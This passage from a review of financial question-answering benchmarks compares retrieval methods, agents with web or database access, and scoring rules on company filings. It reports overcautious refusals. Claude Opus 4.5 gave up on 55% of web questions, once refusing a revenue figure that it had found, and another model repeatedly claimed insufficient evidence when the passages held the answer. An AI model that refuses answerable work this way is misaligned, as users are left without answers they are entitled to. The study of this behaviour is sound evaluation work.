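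A bias of that size would probably not explain Claude Opus 4.6's lead. Suppose 15% of each model's answers are wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of the other models' wrong answers but 18% of its own. Opus's score would rise by only about one point relative to the others, but it leads Kimi K2.6 by five. The judge also had a written answer to compare against, which should leave less room for bias.

The overall level of the scores is less certain. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra et al., 2026) tested two judges on financial questions with numerical answers. One of the researchers graded 504 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the researcher 91.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 90.0%. When they disagreed with the researcher, Claude tended to accept answers the researcher had rejected, while DeepSeek tended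 to reject answers the researcher had accepted. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised scores by 4 to 15 points, but the differences under study remained.

Spörer used other Claude models and more detailed instructions, so these numbers do not apply directly here. They are still a reason to trust the ranking more than the exact percentages. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating such judges against answers that people have reviewed.

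Before the full run, people checked every answer that the judge had marked wrong from a subset of the models, and corrected the answer key where it was at fault. They revised 67 entries that were incomplete and 15 that contained unsupported claims, 2.8% of the total. This review could not uncover mistakes that the models and the key had in common, or wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

The rules for partial credit allow an answer with 60% of the key metrics to pass, so an analyst filling in a spreadsheet from a passing answer might still have four out of ten cells empty. The rules are stricter for questions about segments, where an answer has to name all the major ones.

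About a third of the questions, those on segments and legal form, do not primarily ask for a figure. For example, all twenty models correctly identified Toyota as a Japanese joint-stock company, and that answer counts as much towards the overall score as a correct revenue figure. The 65% success rate therefore covers a mixture of tasks, and the rate for single figures could be higher or lower.

The rate also comes from a single, deliberately simple pipeline. Spörer tried giving the models ten chunks instead of five, re-ranking the chunks for each model, and asking the question separately for each chunk, but saw no gain large enough to justify the cost of running all twenty models that way. Spörer still expects a stronger search to raise accuracy, such as one that combines embeddings with keyword matching or uses a graph of the facts in the report.

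## Experiments that change the retrieval step

Spörer gave every model the same retrieved passages and attributed almost half of the failures to the search. Other experiments measure the effect of retrieval more directly. They keep the questions and the model the same and change only how the text reaches the model, so any difference in accuracy must come from retrieval. Researchers often include a run in which they supply the right passage by hand, to measure how accurate the model would be with a perfect search.

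### FinanceBench's five setups

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in November 2023, described in *FINANCEBENCH*. Their test has 10,231 questions about filings, mostly 10-Ks, from 40 US-listed companies. For the experiment, they used 150 of the questions to test 16 configurations, each combining a model, a way of supplying text and an order for the parts of the prompt. They graded all 2,400 answers by hand.

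A third of the 150 questions ask for figures or ratios from the main financial statements. The others include broader questions, such as whether a company's operating margins are consistent.

GPT-4-Turbo was tested in five setups. In two of them, the software searched an index, a searchable store of chunks. One setup used a single index for all 360 filings, and the other used a separate index for each filing, so the search covered only the right one. In another setup, the model received the filing itself, cut to the first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens if it was too long. The table shows the number of answers out of 150.

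| What GPT-4-Turbo received | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No documents | 14 | 5 | 131 | 9% |
| Passages from an index of all filings | 29 | 20 | 101 | 19% |
| Passages from an index of the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 | 50% |
| The filing, or most of it | 118 | 26 | 6 | 79% |
| The pages with the evidence | 128 | 22 | 0 | 85% |

The published table lists 126 unanswered questions in the first row, but its totals add up only with 131.

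Islam and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo failed on 81% of the questions when it used the shared index, declining to answer 101 and answering 20 incorrectly. Among the questions it did answer, it got 59% right with the shared index, 82% with the index of the right filing, 82% with the filing in the prompt, and 85% with the evidence pages. So once the search covered only the right filing, giving the model more of the text mostly led it to answer questions it had refused, and hardly changed the share of its answers that were correct.

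Llama 2, an open model, used the same kinds of index but rarely declined to answer. With the shared index it also got 29 questions right, but it got 104 wrong and left only 17 unanswered. When the search failed, GPT-4-Turbo usually gave no answer, while Llama 2 usually gave a wrong one.

Suresh and colleagues report that the filings behind the 150 questions average about 117,000 tokens, so the cut to 100,000 tokens probably removed the end of many of them. Islam and colleagues accepted the cut partly because nearly all the questions concern the earlier parts of the filings.

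The order of the prompt mattered even more than the choice of index. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 79% to 25% when the question came before the filing instead of after it, and Claude 2's fell from 76% to 37%. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of the question over thousands of tokens of filing. With only the evidence pages in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first. An experiment on retrieval therefore has to keep both the model and the prompt fixed.

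Models have since become much better at using the right text. *PRISM* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, when given the relevant passages, answered 94% of the 150 questions correctly, and 98% with the paper's own prompt. Models still need the documents. In *Auditable by Construction* (2026), a model without them answered only 16.7% of FinanceBench questions correctly, even after a review of the automatic grades. A strong model can now improve on this test mostly through better search.

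### Finding the filing, the page and the passage

Restricting the search to the right filing raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 19% to 50%, but this does not show what went wrong inside the filing. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, investigated this with the same 150 questions. Their software cut the filings into chunks of 1,024 tokens and returned the five closest to the question. They measured the results at three levels:

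- **Filing:** the share of questions for which at least one of the five chunks came from the right filing.
- **Page:** the share of the relevant pages that supplied at least one chunk.
- **Passage:** how closely the wording of the best chunk matched the evidence, from 0 to 1.

They then repeated the search within only the right filing, and again within only the right pages. The last column below gives the share of 50 questions on figures and ratios that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered with a number close to the right one.

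| Where the software searched | Filing found | Pages found | Passage match | Right number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All filings, plain embedding search | 88% | 34% | 0.35 | not reported |
| All filings, best standard combination | 93% | 46% | 0.40 | 12% |
| Right filing only | 100% | 60% | 0.42 | 26% |
| Right pages only | 100% | 100% | 0.59 | 34% |

The plain search usually found the right filing but missed two thirds of the relevant pages. Restricting the search to that filing raised the share of relevant pages it found by 26 percentage points. A filing counts as found if just one of the five retrieved chunks comes from it, so the other four can come from other filings, such as the same company's reports for other years, and displace the relevant pages. Even within the right filing, the search still missed 40% of the relevant pages, so choosing the page was the weakest step.

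The passage measure is harder to interpret, since a chunk that contains the whole answer can still score well below 1 if it is longer or shorter than the evidence the annotators marked.

Kobeissi and Langlais treat the results for the right filing and the right pages as upper bounds, but the 60% figure is a bound only for plain embedding search, and a better ranking method can exceed it. On the questions about figures and ratios, plain search found 68% of the relevant pages when restricted to the right filing. A page-ranking model they trained found 81% while searching all the filings.

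Accuracy also depends a lot on the model that reads the text, as the last column shows. Qwen2.5-7B got only 34% of the numbers right when given the right pages, even though the scoring accepted any number within 3% of the answer, so a perfect search would not fix most of this model's failures. GPT-5 got 94% right with supplied passages, which suggests that a perfect search would prevent most of a strong model's failures.

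### Ranking the pages of one report

One LEDGER task tests the choice of page on a much larger scale. Moslonka and colleagues reused the 10,000 questions from their single-figure test, gave the search software the right report each time and had it rank the pages. ColBERT, the best of three methods, had a recall of 0.370 in its top five pages. SPLADE, a keyword method that learns how much weight to give each word, reached 0.272, and BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 0.265.

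Recall counts every page that gives the figure, even in passing. If revenue appears on ten pages, retrieving five pages that all give it yields a recall of only 0.5. This result therefore does not mean that the figure was missing from the top five pages 63% of the time.

Moslonka and colleagues also averaged 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant page. ColBERT scored 0.475, slightly below the 0.5 that a method would score if it always ranked the first relevant page second.

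Pages full of numbers are hard to rank partly because an ordinary embedding condenses all the text on a page into one set of coordinates. A question about the revenue of Norbeck Tools, an invented company, concerns one row of the income statement, but the statement also covers costs, taxes and earnings per share, and its digits carry little information about the subject. A paragraph of commentary that repeats the word "revenue" may therefore seem closer to the question. Keyword search has a different weakness, because the company's name, the year and the word "revenue" may appear on dozens of pages.

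ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for each token and compares each word in the question with its best match on the page, so a single row label can affect the page's score. Moslonka and colleagues attribute ColBERT's lead to this matching. However, it took 869 seconds for the whole task, compared with 66 for BM25.

The retrieved pages were not passed to a language model, so the accuracy of a full pipeline on these questions is unknown. Qwen3.6-27B answered 91.4% of the same questions correctly when given the whole report. To match that with five pages, a pipeline would need a search that returns a usable page for more than nine in ten questions.

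### Restricting the search to one company and year

Software can label every chunk with its company and year and search only the chunks whose labels match the question. None of the published experiments covered here compares results with and without such a filter. The closest evidence comes from the runs restricted to the correct filing, which work like a filter that makes no mistakes. This restriction raised accuracy on FinanceBench from 19% to 50% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 19% to 41% for Llama 2, and raised Kobeissi and Langlais's page recall from 34% to 60%. Most changes to the ranking method produce smaller gains.

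A user who uploads a single report gets this benefit automatically. But a year filter does not remove comparative figures, so the model still has to choose the right column.

*Text-Only vs. Table-Aware Retrieval for Financial Question Answering on Public SEC Filings* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a university course project, tested four search methods on 112 FinanceBench questions about 10-Ks, with every search filtered by company, year and filing. Each method returned useful evidence in its top ten results for at least 95.5% of the questions. One of the four was BM25, whose top five results in Kobeissi and Langlais's unfiltered test included the right filing for only 32% of questions. The filters probably explain much of the difference, but Zhao and colleagues also counted ten results instead of five and accepted evidence from neighbouring pages.

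The answers were much worse than the search. Accuracy ranged from 52.2% to 62.1%, with half a point for a partly correct answer. In 188 of the 192 answers that fell short, the model reported insufficient evidence although the passages contained the answer.

Part of the gap may come from the setup. The model, gpt-oss-20b, could generate only 256 tokens, including its reasoning, and some of the top ten results may not have been in the prompt. The experiment still shows that a high retrieval score does not guarantee a good answer.

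### Reranking and rewriting the question

Plain embedding search is fast because the software computes each chunk's embedding before the user asks a question. Reranking adds a slower step. A second model reads the question together with each of the top 20 or 30 chunks, scores how well they fit and puts the best chunks first. Reranking cannot recover a chunk that the first search missed.

Kobeissi and Langlais compared reranking with other changes on their 150 questions. The table shows page recall in the top five results across all filings.

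| Search method | Pages found |
|---|---:|
| Plain embedding search | 34% |
| Reranking | 41% |
| Searching with one invented passage | 40% |
| Searching with four invented passages | 42% |
| Reranking and four invented passages | 46% |
| Their own trained page ranking | 55% |
| Spelling out abbreviations in the question | 27% |
| Combining embeddings and keywords | 23% |
| Keywords alone (BM25) | 7% |

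The invented passages imitate the formal accounting language of filings, which short, conversational questions lack. For Norbeck, a model might write "Norbeck Tools reported consolidated revenue of $5,100 million for 2025", and the software would then search for chunks that resemble this sentence. The invented amount does no harm as long as it stays out of the final prompt.

The largest gain came from Kobeissi and Langlais's own method, which ranks whole pages first and then searches for chunks within the top 20. They trained it on FinanceBench questions and tested it on questions about other filings, but the training filings could include another year's report from the same company, which would make the test easier. The method found 62% of the relevant pages for 10-Ks, compared with 45% for the best standard combination, but only 10% for earnings documents, compared with 36%. Kobeissi and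 Langlais conclude in a later conference paper, *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering* (2026), that no single strategy closes the gap uniformly.

*Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (Cheng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from reranking, based on tests of its own pipeline on 1,500 questions about 10-Ks. Reranking raised the share of answers that were at least basically correct from 33.5% to 49.0% and cut the share that were completely wrong from 35.3% to 22.5%. GPT-4.1 both wrote and graded the answers.

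These gains may not carry over to extracting figures, because 84.5% of the questions in the underlying collection are qualitative. Part of the improvement may also come from shorter prompts, because the reranking step removed weak passages and usually kept five to ten, while the other version always passed on ten.

Better retrieval does not always produce better answers. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made search methods on questions about US filings. For questions with a single relevant passage, reranking the results of one embedding search raised the share of questions for which that passage was in the top five from 20.2% to 32.8%. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 18.0% to 23.8%, but GPT-5's rose only from 25.0% to 26.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

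Reranking may also be worth using to save money. When Ng and colleagues used it to shorten the list of passages a model had to rank, the cost per question fell by about 35%, with no detectable change in ranking quality.

*FinSAgent* also reports gains from changing the search queries. Replacing a single search with several specialised ones raised recall on FinanceBench from 58% to 71%. Recall rose to 80% when the software received summaries of the filings before writing its searches, but the complete system, which added further filtering, reached only 76%. All these versions passed on about 35 chunks, so the gains did not come from supplying more text. However, the developers were again testing their own system.

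### Combining embeddings with keyword search

Embeddings capture similar meanings, while keyword search finds exact names, years and accounting terms. A combination of the two, called hybrid search, ought to benefit from both, as Spörer expects. The experiments give little support for this:

- Kobeissi and Langlais found 23% of the relevant pages with hybrid search and 34% with embeddings alone.
- Zhao and colleagues had the same recall with both, but answer accuracy was 57.6% with hybrid search and 62.1% with embeddings.
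- In *FinSAgent*, adding keyword search to a basic pipeline improved the average answer score on two collections of questions and lowered it on three.
- For Jiang and colleagues' single-passage questions, hybrid search put the right passage in the top five 12.5% of the time. Keywords alone managed 33.4% and embeddings alone 20.2%.

The way the software merges the two lists can explain such results. Kobeissi and Langlais used a common formula that gives each chunk a score based on its rank in each list:

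score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank in list A) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank in list B)

A chunk ranked first in one list and absent from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A chunk ranked twentieth in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, so it ranks higher. The formula favors chunks that both searches find, which helps only if both searches are reasonably good.

If the lists have no chunks in common, the merged list alternates between them, and the weaker search fills about half the places. Jiang and colleagues, who used a different formula, found very little overlap. For single-passage questions, about 4% of the top passages from either search appeared in both lists.

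How much keyword search helps also depends on the question. When Jiang and colleagues asked about changes at one company over several years, keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time and embedding search did so 74.7% of the time, probably because a year is an exact term. For comparisons between companies, embedding search found evidence on more than one company in 23.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% for keyword search. These differences are a reason to test hybrid search on your own reports before adopting it.

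### Splitting by pages and tables

Splitting a report every 1,000 tokens can separate a table from its headings, but there is little evidence that following the document's structure instead improves retrieval. Kobeissi and Langlais's trained ranking, which treats each page as a unit, did well, but the gain could come from the training rather than the pages. They also tried searching small chunks and passing on the larger sections around them, but this found only 13% of the relevant pages.

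Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary embedding search with a method that searched text and tables separately and then merged the results. Both methods could retrieve chunks made from groups of eight table rows. The separate method was 58.5% accurate, compared with 62.1% for the ordinary one. On 52 numerical questions, the separate method scored slightly higher, 55.8% against 53.8%, a difference of about one question.

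Some table chunks were hard to use because their headings were generic or the rows that the question needed were in another group. For a question about 3M's capital expenditure in 2018, keyword search returned nearby management commentary or general prose instead of the row with the figure.

### Searching a graph of companies and facts

A graph stores items such as companies, filings and reported facts as linked points. Software can follow the links from a company to its filing for a given year, and then to a fact, without judging which texts look similar.

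*Auditable by Construction* tested its own graph-based system on FinanceBench and concluded that the graph "does not pay for itself in answer correctness". This result deserves some weight because developers have little reason to understate the benefits of their own system. The graph did make answers easier to check, although a person still had to inspect the citations. The software could trace every selected item to its source, and repeated searches returned identical results for all 145 questions.

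*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports a large advantage for graph search on a different kind of task. It tested each method on 20 questions about a collection of 167,050 filings from 10,511 companies. Each question was asked three times and counted as solved only if all three answers were right. Graph search solved 16, a model that wrote database queries solved 10, and embedding search solved 3.

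The graph failed on questions that required grouping and totalling values from a table, and database queries worked better on these. The database method gave six confident but false answers, all because it confused people with the same surname. The test had only 20 questions, which is too few for a general conclusion. The questions also concern connections between people and companies more than line items, so someone who wants the revenue from one known report has little reason to build a graph.

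### Figures scattered over several filings

Search becomes much harder when the answer depends on several filings. Jiang and colleagues built Fin-RATE to test this, with 7,500 questions on 2,472 filings from 43 companies. A third of the questions need one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Many require analysis as well as figures, and an answer must be complete to count as correct.

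The table compares models' accuracy, in percent, when they are given the right passages and when they are given five retrieved passages. The retrieved results are for whichever of five search methods worked best in each case.

| Model | One passage: supplied | retrieved | Several companies: supplied | retrieved | Several years: supplied | retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 43.0 | 26.2 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
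| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 19.7 | 5.6 |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 1.6 |

Human experts scored 92.4%, 82.7% and 85.9% on the three types with the passages supplied.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The retrieved runs sampled 500 questions per type and, for the two harder types, included only questions with at most five relevant passages. GPT-5 could also search the web in the runs with supplied passages. Its grades carried 74% of the weight in scoring the two harder types, which might favour its own answers, though this matters less when comparing its results with each other.

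All four models did worse with retrieved passages on every type of question. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, had the best score when given a single passage but lost more than four fifths of it with search. GPT-5 lost less, falling from 43.0% when it was always given the passage marked as relevant to 26.2% with search. The search returned that passage for only 32.8% of the questions, so given its 43.0% accuracy with the passage, GPT-5 must have found some answers elsewhere. Companies often repeat the same fact in several filings, so counting only one passage as relevant can understate what a search finds.

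Retrieval worked worst for questions that compare companies. Even the best method found less than a tenth of the relevant passages in its top ten results, and for 57.6% of these questions the results did not cover all the companies. Part of the problem is that the model received only five passages, while a comparison needs 5.6 on average. Several passages from one company could also leave no room for another.

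Retrieval errors clearly reduce accuracy a lot, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But GPT-5 still failed on more than half of the questions of each type when it had the right passages, so better retrieval alone would not solve most of these tasks.

The list of error types includes two that also matter when a model extracts a single figure. A "units and scales" error is a misused unit, a confusion between a ratio and an absolute value, or a wrong currency. A "time mismatch" is a figure from the wrong year or quarter. Time mismatches made up 5.0% of the errors on questions about several years, a larger share than on the other two question types. The share is low partly because many questions ask for explanations, which can fail in other ways.

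In one example, a company earned 70% of its revenue from one region in 2022 and 65% in 2023. The model found both numbers but swapped the years, so it reported a rise instead of a fall. In a second example, it reported a different company's improved finances as Cadiz's, although Cadiz's cash position had worsened.

For a series of simple figures, such as ten years of revenue, a user can avoid much of this difficulty by searching each report separately and combining the results in a spreadsheet. Each search then covers only one company and one report, and the user can more easily check the label, year and unit of each figure before comparing figures.

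## Tests of agents that search for figures themselves

An agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own searches or database queries before it answers. A chatbot with web access works this way when someone asks it for a company's revenue without uploading a report. An agent receives only the question, whereas in most of the tests so far a person or a fixed program had already chosen the report.

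### What the agent has to decide

To return the right figure, the agent has to do five things:

1. Identify the company, whose name may resemble that of a subsidiary or an unrelated business.
2. Choose a source. The same figure may appear in an annual report, a press release, a database and a news article, sometimes with different values.
3. Find the line item.
4. Choose the period, which depends on when the company's financial year ends.
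5. Decide that it has enough evidence, and commit to an answer.

One question in *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the software company Dayforce overstated its adjusted EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) "last year", if software development counts as a real cost. The question doesn't specify the year or the adjusted figure, so the agent first has to work out that they are 2024 and $410.5 million. EBIT under the accounting rules was $104.1 million, so an agent that mistook it for adjusted EBIT would start from a figure about a quarter as large.

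### FinRetrieval's questions and tools

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, tested agents on 500 questions, each with a single reported number as its answer. The numbers come from the database of Daloopa, a company whose analysts collect data from the filings, earnings releases and presentations of more than 4,000 companies. For each question, software sampled a figure from the database, and GPT-5.1 wrote the question from a screenshot of the source document. For example, one answer is $472 million, the amortisation of intangible assets that Stryker, a medical technology company, reported for 2020.

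Only a third of the questions concern a full year, and most of the others concern a quarter. Just over half are about the main financial statements. The rest cover segments, company forecasts and operating measures such as the number of cinema systems on order, so the annual report would not always contain the answer.

All the agents could search the web. In eight of the 14 configurations, they could also query Daloopa's database, which takes three steps:

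1. Look up the company's identifier.
2. Search the company's list of data series by keyword. A data series is one line item or other measure over time.
3. Request the value for a particular period.

GPT-5.2 graded the 7,000 answers. It accepted equivalent units, such as $1.5 billion for $1,500 million, and counted a declined answer as wrong.

### Accuracy with web search and with a database

The table gives accuracy in percent, with each model's reasoning mode off and on. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so its "off" scores are for a low setting.

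| Model | Web only: reasoning off | on | Web and database: reasoning off | on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0 | 19.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | not tested | 81.8 | 86.0 |

Kim and Huang emphasise that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71 points higher with the database than without it, but that gain is exceptional. The gains of 21 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 18 for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning on, are better guides to the database's usual benefit. The database also nearly eliminated the differences between the three models, which all scored within 1.6 points of one another when they had it.

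Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 most, raising its accuracy with the database by 9 points, but its median response time rose from 10 to 31 seconds. Kim and Huang attribute the accuracy gain to better choices of data series. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 searched the list of series about once per question, compared with 1.8 times for Claude Opus 4.5. With reasoning, it searched only slightly more often but chose more carefully from the results.

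### Why Claude Opus 4.5 did badly on the web

The search tool is part of the explanation. Claude's tool returned only snippets, the short extracts that appear under search results, and a snippet seldom includes a whole financial table. According to the paper's main text, the other two models' tools could open full pages and read tables in PDFs. But an appendix describes snippets as a limit on all the models, so the size of Claude's disadvantage is unclear.

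Claude also gave up on 55% of the questions. It often found relevant information but then either declined to answer or kept searching until it reached the 120-second limit. GPT-5.2 gave up on 8% and Gemini 3 Pro on fewer than 1%. In one case, a snippet gave the requested quarterly revenue as $45.2 billion, but Claude replied that it could not verify the exact figure from primary sources.

Kim and Huang attribute 35 points of the gap to Claude giving up and 36 to the search tool. This split is a rough estimate, because they did not test Claude with a tool that opens full pages. Claude might have given up less often with such a tool.

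The scoring also treats a declined answer like a wrong one, which hides a difference that matters to users. If Claude gave up on 55% of the questions and answered 20% correctly, it gave a wrong figure for about 25%. The same calculation gives about 30% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21% for GPT-5.2. By this estimate, Claude's share of wrong figures was between those of the other two models, although it returned far fewer correct ones.

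Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* describes an index that isolates the effect of the search tool by using the same model and surrounding software for every tool. With Keenable, the best tool for finance so far, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.9% on analysts' tasks. The sources the agent cited were the first search result 80% of the time. Finding a promising source may therefore be easier than using it correctly, although an agent can also cite the wrong source.

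### The best configuration's 46 errors

Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning and the database got 46 of the 500 questions wrong. Kim and Huang traced each error through the agent's queries:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong period | 29 | 63% |
| Wrong data series | 9 | 20% |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 7 | 15% |
| Wrong sign | 1 | 2% |

An agent that chose the wrong data series, the database equivalent of reading the wrong row, might return gross production instead of net production, or one component instead of the total. Claude's accuracy was 93% when the first keyword search returned the right series, which happened 87% of the time, and 77% when it didn't. Part of this gap is probably because the questions for which the search failed were harder.

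Some of the period errors arose because Daloopa stored a figure under an unexpected period. It listed the timeshare company Marriott Vacations Worldwide's full-year 2020 contract sales of $656 million under the fourth quarter, so a query for the full year did not find them. Forecasts were also confusing because Daloopa files them under the period in which the company announced them. One agent looked up the software company Domo's revenue forecast under the quarter it covered and found $60 million, from a later announcement, instead of the correct $56.5 million.

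Better models did not make fewer period errors. The eight database configurations made 213 in total, an average of about 27, and the best configuration made 29. This suggests that the main cause was the database's labels, which were the same for every model.

### One financial year with two labels

The most important of these labels is the name of the financial year. Many companies have a year that does not match the calendar, such as April to March. Some people name such a year after the calendar year in which it ends, and others after the one in which it starts. Daloopa uses the starting year:

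| Financial year | Named by its end | Daloopa's label |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 2022 | 2021FY |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 2023 | 2022FY |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 2024 | 2023FY |

One question was about revenue in the year that ended in March 2023. The agent interpreted the question correctly but requested "2023FY" instead of the right label, "2022FY". In Daloopa's database, "2023FY" means April 2023 to March 2024, so the agent got the revenue for the following year.

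The error resembles one made by reading the wrong column on a supplied page, except that the agent never saw the column heading. Annual reports normally print the date the year ended, and XBRL tags record the start and end dates, but a short label such as "2023FY" omits these dates.

More precise wording from the user would not have helped, because the question already specified when the year ended. Kim and Huang recommend explaining the convention in the database tool's description. They think this could prevent most of the remaining errors, but they did not test it. Until a provider adds this explanation, users can look up a figure they already know for the same company and check which year the database assigns it to.

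### Why accuracy was higher for US companies

The naming convention also helps explain why the best configuration was right on 93.4% of questions about US companies but only 87.8% of those about other companies. A financial year that runs from January to December has the same name under both conventions, because it starts and ends in the same calendar year. For companies with such a year, accuracy was 95.6% in the US and 95.8% elsewhere.

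Accuracy was much lower for companies with other year-ends, at 64.7% for March and 78.6% for September, though these results are based on only 17 and 42 questions. The company's year-end was unknown or not in December for 48% of the questions about non-US companies and 24% of those about US companies.

The published figures imply that accuracy in this group was about 79% for non-US companies and 86% for US ones. The numbers are small, so that difference could be due to chance. The year-end therefore explains the overall gap better than the country does. A US company with a September year-end can cause the same trouble as a Japanese one with a March year-end.

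### Daloopa's role and the case for a database

FinRetrieval was written by two employees of Daloopa, which sells the database and supplied the answer key. They disclose this, but the design still favours the database in three ways.

First, every question is about a figure that Daloopa has, but real users will sometimes ask about a company or line item that the database does not cover. Second, if Daloopa recorded a figure wrongly, an agent that repeated the mistake would pass, while one that read the original report correctly would fail. Kim and Huang found 22 failures caused by problems in the data, such as mislabelled series. Third, they manually reviewed answers marked wrong, but only for the configurations with the database. That review corrected 13 grading mistakes in 524 answers, so a similar check would probably have raised the web scores by about a point at most. Nobody checked how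 often the judge accepted wrong answers.

These advantages probably do not explain the whole gain of about 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. A database helps because analysts have already found the figure and recorded its unit, so the agent only has to match the company, series and period.

Instead of having a model search the web or a database, a user could download the right report and give it to the model. In the LEDGER test, Qwen3.6-27B found 91.4% of single figures this way, about the same as the best agents with Daloopa's database. The two tests used different questions, and LEDGER's covered only common items, so the results do not show which method is better. Kim and Huang did not test giving the model the report.

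### Exact matches and a 5% tolerance

Daloopa has also published a comparison of chatbots, again using its own data as the answer key and including its own product. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* is therefore weak evidence on which product is best, but it shows how much the scoring rule can change a result. These are the scores for ChatGPT, which was running GPT-5 at the time:

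| Accepted difference from the answer key | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---:|
| None | 64.2% |
| 1% | 76.2% |
| 5% | 81.8% |
| 10% | 85.2% |

An exact-match rule rejects some answers that most users would accept. By one measure, the Brazilian education company YDUQS had adjusted earnings of 1,458.7 million reais in 2022. The chatbot Grok 4 answered 1,459 million, which counted as wrong even though it differs by only 0.02%.

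A wide tolerance, by contrast, can accept wrong figures. A 10% tolerance would accept the previous year's revenue for the invented company Norbeck Tools, since it is only 8.7% below the right figure. LEDGER's much narrower tolerance would reject that figure but still accept the rounded YDUQS figure.

The scores with a tolerance seem to leave out declined answers. Claude Opus 4.1 without the database declined 159 of the 500 questions, so it could have been close to the right value on at most 68% of them, yet Daloopa reports 79.2% within 10%. The published error counts imply that ChatGPT declined at most 17 questions. Including these would lower its score at the 5% tolerance by no more than about three points, so most of the rise from 64.2% is real.

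### The right table but the wrong row

Agents also misread documents after finding them. *FinanceComplexQA* tested this with 2,026 questions in Chinese and English on 1,009 financial documents. It used two agents that are mainly programming tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each with several models. The agents could plan their work, call tools and revise an answer before submitting it.

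Manual inspection showed that many failures occurred after the system had found relevant evidence. It might read the wrong row of the right table, or find a paragraph about the right company but overlook which period it covered. When comparing numbers, systems also used a figure for the whole group instead of one segment, dropped a minus sign from a cash flow table, or confused percentages with percentage points.

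Norbeck's net income, for example, rose from 8.01% of revenue in 2024 to 8.35% in 2025. That is an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or a relative increase of 4.3%. An agent could read net income and revenue correctly for both years and still report the wrong kind of increase.

*FinanceComplexQA* describes these errors without counting them, so it does not show how often an agent misreads a table it has found. Its documents average only 16 pages and include investment research and government bulletins, so the scores are a poor guide to accuracy on annual reports.

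On English company reports, PageIndex, a retrieval pipeline that preserves the structure of pages and tables, scored 83.3 with GPT-5.4, while the agent Claude Code scored 80.6 with Claude Sonnet 5. On Chinese company reports, Claude Code scored higher, with 65.6 against 57.1 for PageIndex. The two systems used different models, so the results do not isolate the effect of using an agent. Across all tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 took about 51 seconds and 46,000 tokens per question, while PageIndex took 12 seconds and 16,000 tokens.

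The grading may be unreliable for some document types. In samples that people reviewed, correctness scores ranged from 92 for English investment reports to 0 for government bulletins. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 70 on the bulletins. The paper suggests that some reference answers may need more careful calibration.

### The Finance Agent Benchmark

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) tests agents on the work of a junior financial analyst, using 537 questions written by experts. When it was introduced, even the best models struggled to score above 50%. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3%, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer.

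The agents can search the web and EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. They can also download a document and ask questions about its text. In one example from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), the agent had to calculate how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. It found the two 10-Ks, added up three monthly figures from each and correctly answered that the number fell by about 79%.

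Vals AI has revised the test several times. The table gives the best published score for each recent version.

| Version | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% |
| 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |

On the current version, 2.1, Google's Gemini 4 Neon is close behind at 68.56%. Inkling 2 Small, a much cheaper open model from Thinking Machines, scored 67.54%.

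Scores on different versions of Vals AI's benchmark are not comparable, so the rise in the best score from 65.40% to 69.47% does not measure progress. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on version 1.1 but 51.51% on version 2, which has harder questions and stricter grading. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on version 2 and 67.85% on version 2.1, for which Vals AI changed the judges and revised the questions.

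Even in version 1.1, only part of the test was pure extraction. One of the nine question types, "Quantitative Retrieval", covered numbers that needed no calculation, such as Salesforce's revenue in one quarter. Models did best on this type and on simple questions about text. Vals AI does not say how many questions belong to each type.

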